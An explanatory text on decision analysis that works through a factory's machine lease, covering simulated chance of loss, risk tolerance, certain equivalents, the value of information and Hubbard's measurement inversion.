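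An analyst with a record of the estimators' past ranges can make this correction by changing the divisor. If 60% of their ranges contained the true value, each range is 2 × 0.84 = 1.68 standard deviations wide, so 1.68 replaces 3.29 in the spreadsheet. With distributions this wide, the normal shape produces a negative number of units in almost 2% of the rows, and the analyst should set production in those rows to zero. This barely changes the chance of loss, because a factory that makes nothing still loses money on the lease.

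Widening the ranges doesn't move their midpoints, so the average net saving is still $200,000. But if the range for output is optimistic, with the right width but 2,500 units too high, the average net saving is really $140,000 and the chance of loss is about 23%. Counting how many ranges contain the true value won't show whether the problem is overconfidence or optimism, so the analyst should also check whether the misses fall mostly on one side.

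### The results together

Each row changes one thing from the original simulation.

| Change | Chance of loss | Average net saving |
|---|---|---|
| None: normal, independent, calibrated | 14.1% | $200,000 |
| Uniform distributions, with the ranges as hard limits | 13.4% | $200,000 |
| Lognormal output | 17.9% | $168,000 |
| 10% chance of losing a major customer | 16.8% | $186,000 |
| Maintenance and labour savings correlated at 0.5 | 16.3% | $200,000 |
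| All three savings correlated at 0.5 | 18.6% | $200,000 |
| Output and savings per unit correlated at −0.5 | 8% | $186,000 |
| Output and savings per unit correlated at +0.5 | 18% | $214,000 |
| 90% ranges that contain the truth 60% of the time | 33% | $200,000 |
| Three-year lease, fresh draws each year | 3% | $600,000 over three years |
| Three-year lease, one draw for all years | 14.1% | $600,000 over three years |

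Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, recommends separating the conclusions that hold under every distribution the evidence allows from those that depend on picking one. In every row of this table, the lease makes money on average by a comfortable margin. The chance of loss is much less settled, ranging from 8% to 33% for the one-year lease. A factory that would accept an 8% chance of loss might well refuse a 33% chance.

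If all three savings have a correlation of 0.5 and the stated ranges contain the truth 75% of the time, the chance of loss is about 29%, double the original figure. Ranges that unreliable seem quite possible for a new machine and briefly trained estimators. Most of the increase comes from the narrow ranges, so an analyst with limited time should probably score the estimators on the factory's past records before refining the correlations.

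## Judging whether the risk is acceptable

Better ranges would make the 14% chance of loss more trustworthy, but the factory would still have to decide whether to accept it. Two managers who agree on every input and on the average net saving of $200,000 can still disagree about signing because one minds losses more. The factory needs a rule for weighing risk against return, and the common rules treat this lease quite differently.

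### Going by the average

The simplest rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value. Signing the lease is worth $200,000 on average and declining it is worth nothing, so the factory signs. It would do the same at any payment below $600,000. Someone who always decides this way is risk neutral. In Hubbard's example, a risk-neutral person would pay up to $10,000 for a 10% chance of winning $100,000, and would value an 80% chance of $12,500 just as highly. Most people are risk averse and would accept a certain amount below the average to avoid the uncertainty.

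The rule suits a company that makes many decisions, each small relative to its resources. Suppose a large company has 20 factories, each considering a lease like this one, and their results are unrelated. Together the leases save $4 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of about $845,000, so an overall loss is practically impossible. If every factory manager refuses because of the 14% chance of a loss, the company gives up an average of $4 million a year to avoid a very small risk. This reasoning fails if the results are related. For example, if one engineer overestimated the labour savings for all 20 factories, every lease would tend to save less than expected.

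The average can mislead when a loss causes further losses. Smith (2004), in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, counts the costs of bankruptcy, expensive emergency finance and a damaged reputation as part of the outcomes. If losing more than $100,000 on the lease would close the factory and destroy a business worth $2 million, the 4.1% chance of such a loss takes $82,000 off the average. The lease would still be worth signing on average, but the $200,000 figure would be much too high.

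### Ceilings on the chance of loss

Another rule is to refuse anything with more than a stated chance of loss. With a 15% ceiling, the factory signs the lease, but with a 10% ceiling it declines unless the machine's owner cuts the payment to about $370,000. A ceiling is easy to state and check, but it doesn't account for how large the loss could be. For example, a 10% ceiling rejects the lease at its current payment but would accept a hypothetical contract with a 95% chance of gaining $263,000 and a 5% chance of losing $1 million.

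| | Lease | Invented contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average result | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Chance of loss | 14% | 5% |
| Average loss when there is one | $75,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Chance of loss × average loss | $10,600 | $50,000 |

Under a 10% ceiling, the factory would turn down the lease and sign the contract, although the contract could ruin it and the lease probably couldn't. The last row, which multiplies the chance of a loss by its size, ranks the two more sensibly, but as Hubbard points out, this calculation again assumes risk neutrality.

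The factory could add a second ceiling, such as no more than a 1% chance of losing over $500,000. That would rule out the contract but allow the lease. It would also rule out a contract with the same 5% risk and an average gain of $5 million, because neither ceiling depends on the gains.

### Risk tolerance

Decision analysts combine gains and losses into a single figure, the certain equivalent. Ronald Howard's *Risk Preference* (1970) defines it as the smallest amount the owner of a gamble would accept in exchange for it. For a risk-averse owner, this is lower than the gamble's average payoff, and the difference is called the risk premium.

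To calculate it, the analyst needs to know the decision maker's risk tolerance, R. Decision Science News' *Risk tolerance* passes on a one-question test from Bob Clemen, the author of a textbook on decisions. What is the largest sum for which you would just be willing to take an even chance of winning it or losing half of it? Suppose the factory's owner would happily risk $50,000 to win $100,000 and would refuse to risk $500,000 to win $1 million. After trying some sums in between, she settles on winning $500,000 or losing $250,000. Her risk tolerance is about $500,000, and

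certain equivalent ≈ mean − variance ÷ (2R)

where the variance is the square of the standard deviation. For the lease, this gives 200,000 − 189,000² ÷ 1,000,000, or about $164,000. She should sign, and she would give up as much as $36,000 of the average net saving to be rid of the risk, for example by paying the machine's owner to guarantee the result. The less risk she tolerates, the larger the deduction. By this formula it uses up the whole $200,000 when R is about $89,000.

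The formula approximates a calculation with exponential utility. Utility is a number for how much the decision maker values an outcome, and here the utility of a net saving x is

u(x) = 1 − e^(−x ÷ R)

Each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, so a loss hurts more than an equal gain helps. The analyst converts every possible outcome to utility, takes the average, and converts that average back to dollars:

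certain equivalent = −R × ln(average of e^(−x ÷ R))

(Under this formula, the even gamble that leaves someone exactly indifferent has a prize of 96% of R. Few people can answer Clemen's question precisely enough for that to matter.)

Howard derives the exponential curve from a condition many people find reasonable. If every outcome of a gamble improves by $100, its certain equivalent should rise by $100 too. Only exponential utility and risk neutrality satisfy this condition. The condition implies that a person's attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on how rich they are, which is plausible for modest sums but not for very large ones. With a risk tolerance of $500,000, an even chance of $10 million or nothing is worth $347,000, and raising the prize to $100 million adds almost nothing to that value. Hardly anyone would value the larger gamble that way, so the owner should use her R only for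 decisions of roughly the size she had in mind when she answered.

Howard shows that, for someone with a fixed risk tolerance R, the certain equivalent of several independent gambles is the sum of their certain equivalents. So if the owner should refuse one lease, she should also refuse 20 of them. Taking 20 leases makes an overall loss less likely, but it also increases the amount she could lose. The large company can go by the average because each lease is small relative to its risk tolerance, so it could do the same with only one lease.

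### When the approximation fails

The approximation uses only the mean and variance. Howard shows that it is exact for exponential utility when the outcomes are normally distributed. For other distributions, it works well if the risk is small. As a guide to what counts as small, Smith gives a standard deviation of a tenth of the risk tolerance, R, at which the risk premium is only about 0.5% of R. At R = $500,000, the lease's standard deviation is 38% of R and the invented contract's is 55%, both above this guide.

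| Risk tolerance | Lease: approximate | Lease: exact | Contract: approximate | Contract: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | $182,000 | $183,000 | $162,000 | $144,000 |
| $500,000 | $164,000 | $166,000 | $124,000 | $36,000 |
| $250,000 | $129,000 | $135,000 | $48,000 | −$280,000 |
| $100,000 | $21,000 | $59,000 | −$179,000 | −$700,000 |

The approximation slightly undervalues the lease, because much of the variance comes from unusually good years. By the exact calculation, the lease is worth signing down to a risk tolerance of about $64,000, while the approximation puts that threshold at $89,000. The approximation dangerously overvalues the contract. At a risk tolerance of $250,000, it values the contract at $48,000, but the owner should refuse the contract unless her risk tolerance is at least $444,000.

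An analyst who has already run the simulation doesn't need the approximation. Two more lines of Python give the exact figure, apart from sampling error:

```python
R = 500_000
print(-R * np.log(np.exp(-net / R).mean()))
```

Someone who finds the even gamble hard to imagine can start from a maximum loss. According to *Interpretation of the Risk Tolerance Coefficient in Terms of Maximum Acceptable Loss*, if L is the most you would risk losing at a 1-in-20 chance, however large the possible gain, your risk tolerance R is about L ÷ 3. With exponential utility, a gamble is worth taking only if the average of e^(−outcome ÷ R) is below 1. Even an unlimited gain can only reduce its own term in that average to zero, which leaves 0.05 × e^(L ÷ R) from the loss. That is below 1 only when L is less than about 3R. An owner with a risk tolerance under $334,000 should therefore refuse a 5% chance of losing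 $1 million, whatever the other 95% offers.

### Choosing a company's risk tolerance

Howard interviewed the top executives of four large oil and chemical companies, and SAS Institute's software manual *The DTREE Procedure* reproduces his 1988 figures. The companies' risk tolerances ranged from $150 million to $2 billion, averaging about 6% of yearly sales and 16% of equity, the owners' stake in the company's accounts. These ratios may not hold for small firms, but they give a rough idea of scale. A risk tolerance of $500,000 would fit a company with about $8 million in sales or $3 million in equity. The lease stops being worthwhile at a risk tolerance of $64,000, which would fit a company with only $1 million in sales or $400,000 in equity, the same amount as the lease payment.

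So an ordinary degree of risk aversion doesn't change the decision, provided the inputs are right. The decision is closer if the estimators are overconfident. If their 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time, the lease's certain equivalent at R = $500,000 falls to about $80,000, and the owner needs a risk tolerance of at least roughly $250,000 to sign.

Smith argues that ratios like Howard's are far too low for companies with many shareholders. Take a shareholder with a personal risk tolerance of $100,000 who has $10,000 invested in a company worth $10 billion. She bears one millionth of whatever the company gains or loses, so she would want it to act as if its risk tolerance were a million times hers, or $100 billion. In general, if p is a shareholder's risk tolerance as a share of her wealth, and f is the share of her wealth that she has in the company, then

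the risk tolerance she wants for the company = company's value × p ÷ f

Smith concludes that if shareholders have no more than 5% of their wealth in a company, the company's risk tolerance should be at least equal to its value. Howard's figure of one-sixth would suit someone whose personal risk tolerance is one-sixth of their wealth and who has everything invested in the company, which describes some managers better than most shareholders.

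This seems right for a large public company, but Smith considers only risks that are unrelated to the shareholders' other risks. A recession that cut the factory's output would probably hurt their other investments as well. By Smith's argument, the risk tolerance should also be much lower for a family that has most of its wealth in one factory. If the family has 90% of its wealth there and p is one-sixth, the factory's risk tolerance should be about 19% of its value, close to the ratios Smith criticises.

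The choice often makes little difference. Smith quotes Howard's estimate that risk preference is a practical concern in only 5–10% of business analyses, even with Howard's lower ratios. An analyst can check whether a decision is one of these by substituting the company's value for R in the approximation. For a public company worth $5 million, the lease's risk premium would be less than $4,000.

### Writing the limits down first

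Hubbard recommends that, before seeing the results for a particular investment, an organisation record how much risk it accepts. He uses a curve he calls the investment boundary, which shows the highest acceptable chance of loss for each average return.

1. Choose a size of investment that is large for the organisation but not unusual.
2. Imagine that it returns 50% a year on average for five years, with a 10% chance of losing money overall. Raise or lower that chance until the investment is only just acceptable.
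3. Do the same for an average return of 100%, then find the lowest return that would be acceptable with no chance of loss.
4. Draw a curve through these points, and make separate curves for small, medium and very large investments.

He says this takes 40 to 60 minutes, whether for one person or a committee of 20. The lease returns an average of 50% on its $400,000 payment over one year. If the factory's curve for one-year commitments of that size allows up to a 20% chance of loss at a 50% return, the lease's risk is acceptable on the original inputs. The risk is too high if the stated ranges contain the true values only 75% of the time, because the chance of loss then rises to 25%.

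Unlike a plain ceiling, the boundary takes account of gains, but it still measures risk only by the chance of loss. Separate curves for different investment sizes help only if investments of the same size can lose similar amounts. The invented contract would pass easily if it cost $400,000 to enter, so the factory should also keep a separate limit on very large losses or calculate the certain equivalent.

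It helps to set limits early, because a manager who wants the machine and has already seen the 14% can easily decide that 15% is acceptable, and because people's willingness to take risks is unstable. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Hubbard describes experiments in which smiling faces on a screen changed how people gambled, and in which remembering a time of anger had the opposite effect to remembering a time of fear. Written limits also let a company delegate. Howard argues that without a stated policy, every uncertain proposal has to go to the person whose preferences count.

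Managers in the same company can differ widely in how much risk they accept if nobody has set a policy. In *The Development of a Corporate Risk Policy for Capital Investment Decisions* (1968), also in the Howard and Matheson collection, Carl Spetzler asked 36 executives of a large industrial company how likely success would have to be before they recommended each of 40 imaginary investments. One was a $50 million project that would either gain $30 million or lose $25 million in present value. It breaks even on average with a 45% chance of success, but at least one executive wanted 95%. The executives' answers typically differed from the group's average by 8 to 12 percentage points on $3 million investments and by 12 to 17 points on $50 million investments.

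During the interviews, many executives also became less cautious about smaller gains and losses after considering very large ones. Real decisions might vary less, because the investments were imaginary and Spetzler had told the executives to express an overall attitude without worrying about consistency. But the differences between executives seem too large for the instructions to explain.

The company's policy makers agreed on a trial policy after two negotiating sessions. Hubbard likewise reports that committees quickly agree on how risk averse they are, even when they disagree about which projects matter most. Quick agreement may partly reflect deference to whoever speaks first, and it doesn't show that the managers will keep to the limits when a project they like falls outside them. The factory's managers could each write down their limits before discussing them, as they did with their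 ranges, and then compare later decisions with the agreed limits.

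## Working out which input is worth measuring

The factory could narrow its ranges before deciding, by asking its customers about next year's orders or sending an engineer to watch the machine at work somewhere else. Either would take time and money, so the factory should first work out how much the answer could be worth. *Quantifying the Value of Information*, the chapter of Hubbard's book on this step, gives three reasons why information can be valuable to a business: it can improve a decision, it can change how other people behave, and it may have a market price. The calculations here cover only the first.

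### What a wrong choice costs

Opportunity loss, also called regret, is the amount by which a choice falls short of the option that would have turned out best. Hubbard gives the example of an advertising campaign that would make $40 million if it works and lose $5 million if it fails, with a 40% chance of failure. The expected opportunity loss is 40% × $5 million = $2 million if the firm runs the campaign and 60% × $40 million = $24 million if it cancels. The firm should run the campaign, but it would do $2 million better on average if it knew the outcome in advance, so the value of perfect information is $2 million.

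If the factory signs the lease, it has an opportunity loss only when the savings fall short of the $400,000 payment. So

value of perfect information = average of max(0, 400,000 − savings)

where max(0, …) is the shortfall if there is one and zero otherwise. In the simulation, this takes one extra column, and the average of that column is about $10,600, the same as the chance of a loss multiplied by the average loss. Declining the lease has an expected opportunity loss of $210,600, and the difference between the two is the average net saving of $200,000.

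A risk-neutral factory should therefore pay at most $10,600 for any study of this lease. *Value of information analysis in telehealth for chronic heart failure management* lists three things that determine the value of information: how good the option looks now, how uncertain it is, and what a wrong decision would cost. The lease looks good now, so 86% of the time perfect information would only confirm the decision to sign. The lease loses money the other 14% of the time, but the loss is usually modest, with more than 40% of losses under $50,000.

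If the payment were $600,000, the average net saving would be zero and perfect information would be worth about $75,000, seven times as much, although the machine would be no more uncertain. The sign of the outcome determines which option is better, but the value of the information also depends on the size of the loss. The invented contract considered earlier has only a 5% chance of a loss, but the loss is $1 million, so perfect information about it is worth $50,000. This example contradicts the claim by Lanzanova, Luedeling and Whitney, in *Enabling Decision-Making for Agricultural Interventions*, that the value depends only on whether the outcome is positive or negative.

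A risk-averse owner would pay more for information about the lease than a risk-neutral one, because knowing the result in advance lets her avoid every loss, and losses matter more to her than equal gains. With a risk tolerance of $500,000, she would pay up to about $17,000.

Information is also worth more when it applies to many decisions. *The cost-effectiveness of a theory-based online health behaviour intervention* estimates the value of perfect information about a programme for new university students at £39 a person, or £18.3 million for everyone who started university in the UK in one year. If 20 factories were considering the same machine, learning what it saves per unit could be worth 20 times as much as it would be to one factory.

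### The value of learning one input

A measurement rarely covers every input. Iskandar gives the standard formulas for the value of learning all the inputs, one input, or the result of an imperfect study. In these formulas, N is the net benefit of an option, E is an average, and max means picking the option with the highest figure.

| What the factory learns | Value |
|---|---|
| Every input | E[max N] − max E[N] |
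| The exact value of one input, x | E[max E[N given x]] − max E[N] |
| The result of a study, y | E[max E[N given y]] − max E[N] |

In each formula, the second term is the average result of the best choice today, which is $200,000 for the lease. The first term is the average result if the factory learns something before it chooses. If it learns one input, x, it works out the average net benefit of each option at that value and picks the better one. The outer average covers all the values x might take. The third formula works the same way, except that the study leaves some uncertainty about x, so the study can't be worth more than learning x exactly. None of the formulas can give a negative value, because the factory could ignore what it learned.

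Suppose the factory could learn only its output for the year, Q. Savings per unit would still average $24, so the average net saving would be 24 × Q − 400,000, and the factory would decline the lease if Q were below 16,667 units. That break-even point is 8,333 units below the mean, or 8,333 ÷ 6,079 = 1.37 standard deviations. For a normal distribution, the value is

24 × 6,079 × (h − 1.37 × p)

where h is the height of the standard bell curve at 1.37, which is 0.156, and p is the chance of a value more than 1.37 standard deviations below the mean, which is 0.085. The bracket comes to about 0.039, and the value of learning output is $5,700.

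Hubbard avoids the formula by cutting the distribution into slices. He multiplies each slice's opportunity loss by its probability, then adds up the results. Slices above the break-even point contribute nothing, because the factory would sign anyway.

| Output | Probability | Typical loss from signing | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,667 to 16,667 units | 4.1% | $24,000 | $980 |
| 12,667 to 14,667 units | 2.3% | $72,000 | $1,680 |
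| 10,667 to 12,667 units | 1.2% | $120,000 | $1,450 |
| 8,667 to 10,667 units | 0.6% | $168,000 | $940 |
| Below 8,667 units | 0.4% | $237,000 | $850 |

These five slices add up to $5,900, and thinner slices bring the total down to $5,700. Hubbard uses thousands of them.

His own example is a $5 million campaign that earns $25 for each unit sold, with a 90% range for sales of 100,000 to 1 million units. He finds that perfect information about sales is worth about $337,000. A direct calculation with a normal distribution gives $325,000, but about $167,000 of that comes from the part of the bell curve below zero, where sales would be negative. Treating those cases as zero sales, so that the firm never loses more than the $5 million it spent, lowers the value to about $269,000. The low tail can supply much of the value of information, so it pays to check that the tail is possible. (For the factory's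 output, the part below zero is too small to matter.)

The other inputs need the same calculation with their own break-even points.

| What the factory learns | Chance of changing the decision | Share of the variance in annual savings | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four inputs | 14.1% | 100% | $10,600 |
| Output | 8.5% | 60% | $5,700 |
| All three savings per unit | 4.3% | 38% | $2,070 |
| Maintenance savings | 0.4% | 16% | $100 |
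| Labour savings | 0.4% | 16% | $100 |
| Raw materials savings | under 0.001% | 6% | 5 cents |

Many analysts rank inputs by their share of the variance in the result. On that measure, maintenance savings look about a quarter as important as output, but knowing them exactly is worth less than a fiftieth as much as knowing output exactly, because they change the result considerably but rarely push it below zero. Straub and colleagues make this distinction in comparing three Swiss sites for storing nuclear waste underground. Some uncertainties have a large effect on the chance that erosion will expose the waste within a million years, but don't change which site is best. The uncertainties that deserve further study are those that might change the choice of site, even though they affect that chance less.

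They also recommend leaving out uncertainty that nobody can reduce. The production manager could learn more about next year's orders by calling her customers, but they couldn't tell her that a competitor will close in August. If half the variance in output comes from events like that, the most she could gain by learning the rest is about $1,000, not $5,700.

The value of measuring an input also depends on what the factory can do with the result. *The value of hedging against energy storage uncertainties when designing energy parks* (Langtry and Choudhary, 2025) models a site near Rotterdam that combines wind, solar power and storage. Resizing the equipment after learning more about how storage performs cut total costs by 18% on average. The option to switch storage technology as well cut them by a further 13%, which was more than it cost to keep that option open. But when the design already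 used two technologies, the option no longer saved more than it cost. The factory can only sign or decline. If the machine's owner also offered a smaller machine at a lower price, a forecast of low output could be worth more, because it might lead the factory to lease the smaller machine.

### Why the values don't add up

The values of learning each of the four inputs alone add up to about $5,900, but learning all four together is worth $10,600. The gap is clearest for the three savings, which are worth about $200 when learned separately and $2,070 when learned as a group.

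The gap exists because the three savings can together cause a loss even when none would alone. For example, a year with maintenance savings of $11, labour savings of −$1 and materials savings of $4 loses money at average output, but the factory would still have signed if it had known any one of those figures alone.

Valuing each input separately can mislead an analyst. Suppose a trial of the machine costs $1,000 and would show the savings on maintenance, labour and materials all at once. The trial could be worth as much as $2,070 if it were accurate enough. But it would look like a waste of money to an analyst who valued the inputs separately, because measuring them is worth only $100 for maintenance, $100 for labour and five cents for materials. It seems better to group the inputs that the same measurement would reveal, and then value each group.

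The order of measurement also matters, because the result of one measurement changes the value of the next. If the factory learns that it will make 25,000 units, knowing the exact savings per unit is still worth $2,070. If it learns that it will make 18,000, it needs savings of $22.22 a unit to break even, and knowing the savings is worth about $20,000. Averaged over all possible outputs, knowing the savings is worth $4,900 to a factory that already knows its output. This is why Hubbard's procedure returns to step 3 after each measurement.

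The values of learning each input separately can also add up to more than the value of learning them all. If each pair of savings has a correlation of 0.5, low maintenance savings suggest that the other two are low as well. Learning maintenance savings alone is then worth about $4,400 instead of $100. Learning labour savings alone is worth the same, and learning materials savings alone is worth about $2,500. These values add up to $11,300, but learning all three savings is worth only $8,500 because some of the information overlaps.

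The same correlation had a much smaller effect on the chance of loss, which rose only from 14.1% to 18.6%. An analyst who assumes independence would get the chance of loss roughly right but still conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the maintenance records aren't worth examining.

### Estimating the values in a large model

The lease is simple enough for formulas, but most business models aren't. The direct way to estimate the value of measuring an input is to run a simulation inside a simulation. For output, the analyst draws one value, holds it fixed while simulating everything else, and records the average net saving, then repeats this for many other values. With 1,000 values and 10,000 rows for each, one input needs 10 million rows, and a model with 80 inputs needs 800 million. Using fewer rows for each value makes the averages noisy, which inflates the estimate because picking the option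 with the best average tends to favor one whose average came out too high by chance.

Another method needs less computation because it reuses the rows of the original simulation. The analyst plots net saving against output and fits a curve through the points. The height of the curve at any output estimates the average net saving at that output, which the inner simulation would have calculated. Straub and colleagues fit such curves to 500 simulated results for a choice between three protection systems. They need a separate curve for each system, since the strength of one has no effect on losses if the owner builds another. The lease needs only one curve, because declining it always gives a net saving of zero.

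In the earlier Python program, the analyst has to keep output in a column of its own:

```python
output = draw(15_000, 35_000)
net = per_unit * output - 400_000

now = max(net.mean(), 0)
print(np.maximum(net, 0).mean() - now)      # learn every input

curve = np.polyval(np.polyfit(output, net, 1), output)
print(np.maximum(curve, 0).mean() - now)    # learn output only
```

The 1 in `polyfit` specifies a straight line, which is exactly right for the lease. Other models may need a more flexible curve, and a badly chosen curve gives the wrong value no matter how many rows there are. With 10,000 rows, the last line of code usually gives an answer within about $600 of $5,700. To value a group of inputs, the analyst fits net saving to all of them at once.

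Imperfect studies are harder, because every possible result of the study creates a new decision to solve. For a bridge or a hillside, each of those decisions can require a long engineering calculation. Friedli, Papaioannou and Straub (2026), in *The Last Expectation*, looked for ways to manage with fewer simulated results. They start from two formulas that give the same value:

- the average gain from changing the decision, counting zero when it doesn't change
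- the average result with the information, minus the average result of today's best choice

Although the formulas are equivalent, their sampling errors can be very different. When 10,000 draws are used to estimate the value of learning the factory's output, and the average net saving at each output is known exactly, the first formula has a standard error of about $250 and the second about $1,350. The second would need 29 times as many draws to be as accurate, because it includes the variation between good years and very good years, which doesn't affect the decision. In other problems, the second can be more accurate. Friedli and colleagues show how to weight the two so that the combination has a lower variance than either. For output, that would reduce the standard error to about $220.

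Ordinary random sampling also wastes effort when few results would change the decision. Of 10,000 random values for maintenance savings, only about 40 are below $7, and the whole estimate depends on them. Importance sampling draws more values from the range that could change the decision and gives each one less weight to compensate. Friedli and colleagues tried this and other techniques on a growing fatigue crack, an unstable slope and an artificial problem with a known answer. The best single technique varied from problem to problem, but suitable combinations consistently helped. A factory with a one-page spreadsheet can run more rows instead of using these techniques.

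### When the evidence supports more than one distribution

All these values depend on the assumed distributions, and are more sensitive to them than the chance of loss is. If the factory's 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time, the chance of loss rises from 14% to 33%, while the value of perfect information rises more than fivefold, from $10,600 to about $59,000. Overconfident estimators, who most need information, therefore greatly underestimate its value.

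Iskandar considers what to do when the evidence allows a set of probability distributions and gives no reason to pick one. One approach is to calculate the value of information under each distribution and report the lowest and highest values. The other is to choose a decision rule that doesn't need a single distribution, such as comparing options by their worst average outcome across the set, and calculate what information is worth to someone who follows that rule. The two approaches can give different answers.

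Suppose the factory must lease one of two machines. Machine X will earn the factory $100,000 if most orders are for small parts and nothing if most are for large parts. Machine Y will do the opposite. The evidence shows only that the chance of mostly small parts is between 40% and 60%. At 40%, the factory would choose Y and gain $60,000 on average. With perfect information it would always gain $100,000, so the information is worth $40,000. The information is also worth $40,000 at 60%, and $50,000 at 50%.

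The highest value here is in the middle of the range, so an analyst who tried only the two extremes would miss it. Iskandar proves that, for perfect information and a set built from a finite list of distributions, one of the listed distributions always gives the lowest value, but a mixture of them may give the highest.

A manager who judges each option by its worst average would value the information at $60,000, which is more than any single probability can justify. Without the information, either machine guarantees her an average of only $40,000, because she assumes 40% when she judges X and 60% when she judges Y. Perfect information about the original lease can't be overvalued this way, because declining gives exactly zero under every distribution. In a choice between two leases, however, this rule could lead her to pay more for research than anyone with a definite probability would think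 it worth.

For the original lease, perfect information is worth $10,600 if the estimators are calibrated and $59,000 if they are right only 60% of the time. A $70,000 study is too expensive in either case. A $20,000 study is too expensive if the estimators are calibrated but might be worthwhile if they aren't, so the factory should score them on past records before it commissions the study.

### The measurement inversion

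By 1999, Hubbard had analysed about 20 large investments in information technology, each with 40 to 80 variables, such as development cost, adoption rate and revenue growth. He calculated the value of information for every variable, and for the vast majority it was zero. The variables with high values were routinely ones that the client had never measured, and those that the client spent most time measuring usually had little or no value. He saw the same pattern in another 40 projects, and by 2014, after more than 80 analyses, he reported it in fields from pharmaceuticals to military logistics. His rule, which he calls the measurement inversion, is that the value of measuring something in a business case is usually inversely proportional to the attention it gets.

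Hubbard's most detailed example is a British insurance company that used function points, a way of estimating the work in a software project from what the software has to do. Three or four full-time staff counted the points. For over 300 projects, the company had kept the project managers' first estimates, the function-point estimates and the actual effort. Hubbard compared them and found that the function-point estimates differed from the managers' but were, on average, no closer to the actual effort, so he concludes that the counting added no value.

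The comparison is unusually good evidence because it uses real outcomes, but the conclusion is slightly too strong. The average of two different but equally accurate estimates is usually better than either. Averaging would cut the typical error by 29% if the errors were unrelated, but by less than 3% if their correlation were 0.9, which seems more likely when one estimate starts from the other. That improvement would hardly pay for four salaries, so Hubbard's practical advice to the company still looks right.

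The general rule has weaker support. "Inversely proportional" describes a relationship between quantities, but Hubbard gives no scale for attention, such as hours or dollars spent on each variable. He compared information values with what he calls clients' past measurement habits, but doesn't say how many of the 80 analyses fitted the pattern or how closely. All the cases come from one firm, which sells the remedy, and its clients hired it because they had decisions they found hard to measure.

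Part of the pattern would also appear if managers measured things sensibly or at random. A company that has tracked its maintenance costs for years knows them well, so more information about them is worth little, which may just mean the tracking worked. Now suppose that 3 of 60 variables are valuable and the staff pick ten to measure at random. They will miss all three 57% of the time. Chance alone could not explain an inversion in nearly every case, but without a count of how often inversions occur, it is hard to say how much is left to explain.

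Hubbard found so many zeros partly because he calculated the value of measuring each variable separately. If the factory's analyst split the savings per unit into 50 independent parts of equal spread, measuring any one part would be worth almost nothing, but measuring all of them would still be worth $2,070. A model with 80 variables will therefore tend to show more zeros than a model with eight, even if both describe the same investment. The method also can't value a variable that nobody put in the model, so the forgotten $40,000 of set-up and return costs would never appear on a list of things to check.

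Some of the best evidence from outside Hubbard's firm comes from agricultural research, though it is not fully independent. In *Decision-Focused Agricultural Research*, Luedeling and Shepherd (2016) report that filling many knowledge gaps normally adds very little to a decision, while a few variables matter more. They began this work in partnership with Hubbard, who also co-wrote *Development goals should enable decision-making* (Shepherd, Hubbard and colleagues, 2015).

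In *Fresh groundwater for Wajir*, Luedeling, Oord and colleagues (2015) studied a plan to pipe groundwater about 110 km to the town of Wajir in northern Kenya. They trained eight local and technical experts to give estimates as ranges, and built a model with about 100 variables. Most of the people involved thought the main risks were the supply and quality of the groundwater. In the model, the main risks were political interference, driven by fears for the water supply in the town where the wells would be, and the water company failing to make a profit. Another important uncertainty was the value to place on fewer infant deaths, which is partly a moral judgement that no measurement could settle.

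The contrast between what people worried about and what the study identified as critical fits Hubbard's claim, but worrying about something is not the same as measuring it. The planners had already arranged studies of the project's finances and social impact, so they had not overlooked these questions, although those studies were unfinished when the research began. The study also identified its critical variables with a regression that ranks inputs by how well they explain variation in the result. A ranking like that would make maintenance savings look important for the lease, although knowing them is worth only $100.

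Lanzanova and colleagues report both a regression ranking and information values for a reservoir in Burkina Faso that was filling with sediment. Profit per ton of vegetables ranked first in the regression and also had a positive information value, so the two methods agreed on the top variable here. The discount rate ranked second, and the decision maker chooses it, at least in part.

None of these studies recorded how much effort went into measuring each variable, so they can't test the inversion itself. They do support the more modest claim that a few inputs matter much more than the rest and that people don't reliably guess which. A proper test would record what organisations had spent on measuring each input to a set of ordinary investment decisions, and only then calculate the information values, for groups of inputs as well as single ones. It would base those values on how uncertain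 each input was before the organisation measured it, so that successful measurements did not count as wasted ones.

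## How much a range must narrow before the decision is clear

Learning the factory's output exactly would be worth $5,700, so no study of output can be worth more than that. To be useful, a study only has to show whether output is above or below the break-even point of 16,667 units. Before any measurement, output has an 8.5% chance of being below that point.

The width of the new range can matter less than where it falls relative to the break-even point. Suppose signed orders rise from 9,000 units to 17,000, and customers rarely cancel. Output could still be anywhere from 17,000 to 35,000, a range only 10% narrower than the original, but the whole range is now above the break-even point, so the decision is clear. Suppose instead that a forecaster gives a range of 14,000 to 19,000 units. This range is a quarter as wide as the original, but the break-even point is almost in the middle of it,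 so leasing and not leasing are almost equally likely to be the better choice. Learning output exactly would then be worth about $12,600, more than twice as much as before the forecast.

Hubbard calls this measuring to the threshold. In his example, a company should invest in remote meetings if its median employee spends more than 7% of their time travelling to meetings that could be held remotely. The first estimate is 3% to 15%. The company samples ten employees and finds only one below 7%. The chance that the median is below 7% is then much smaller than one in ten. If the median were exactly 7%, each employee would have an even chance of being below it, and a sample of ten would include at most one such employee only about 1% of the time. Assuming that every possible share of employees below 7% was equally likely before sampling, the chance that the median is below 7% is now about 0.6%.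 The sample is enough to justify the investment, even though it is too small to give a precise figure for the median.

The factory's threshold is less fixed than the company's 7%, because it depends on the savings per unit. If the factory goes by the average, 16,667 units is still the right threshold, provided that output and savings per unit are independent. But even with signed orders for 17,000 units, the factory could lose money if the savings per unit are lower than expected.

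### What a narrower range does to the chance of loss

Suppose a measurement halves the range for output. The effect on the lease depends on where the new range falls.

| 90% range for output | Chance that output is below 16,667 | Average net saving | Chance of loss | Value of then learning output exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 to 35,000 (original) | 8.5% | $200,000 | 14.1% | $5,700 |
| 20,000 to 30,000 | 0.3% | $200,000 | 6.6% | $70 |
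| 15,000 to 25,000 | 14% | $80,000 | 26% | $5,000 |

In the second row, the range is half as wide as before, but the chance that output is below the break-even point has dropped by a factor of almost 30. This illustrates Hubbard's point that uncertainty about a threshold can fall much faster than uncertainty about the quantity itself. The remaining 6.6% chance of loss comes mostly from the savings per unit, so further work on output would be almost worthless.

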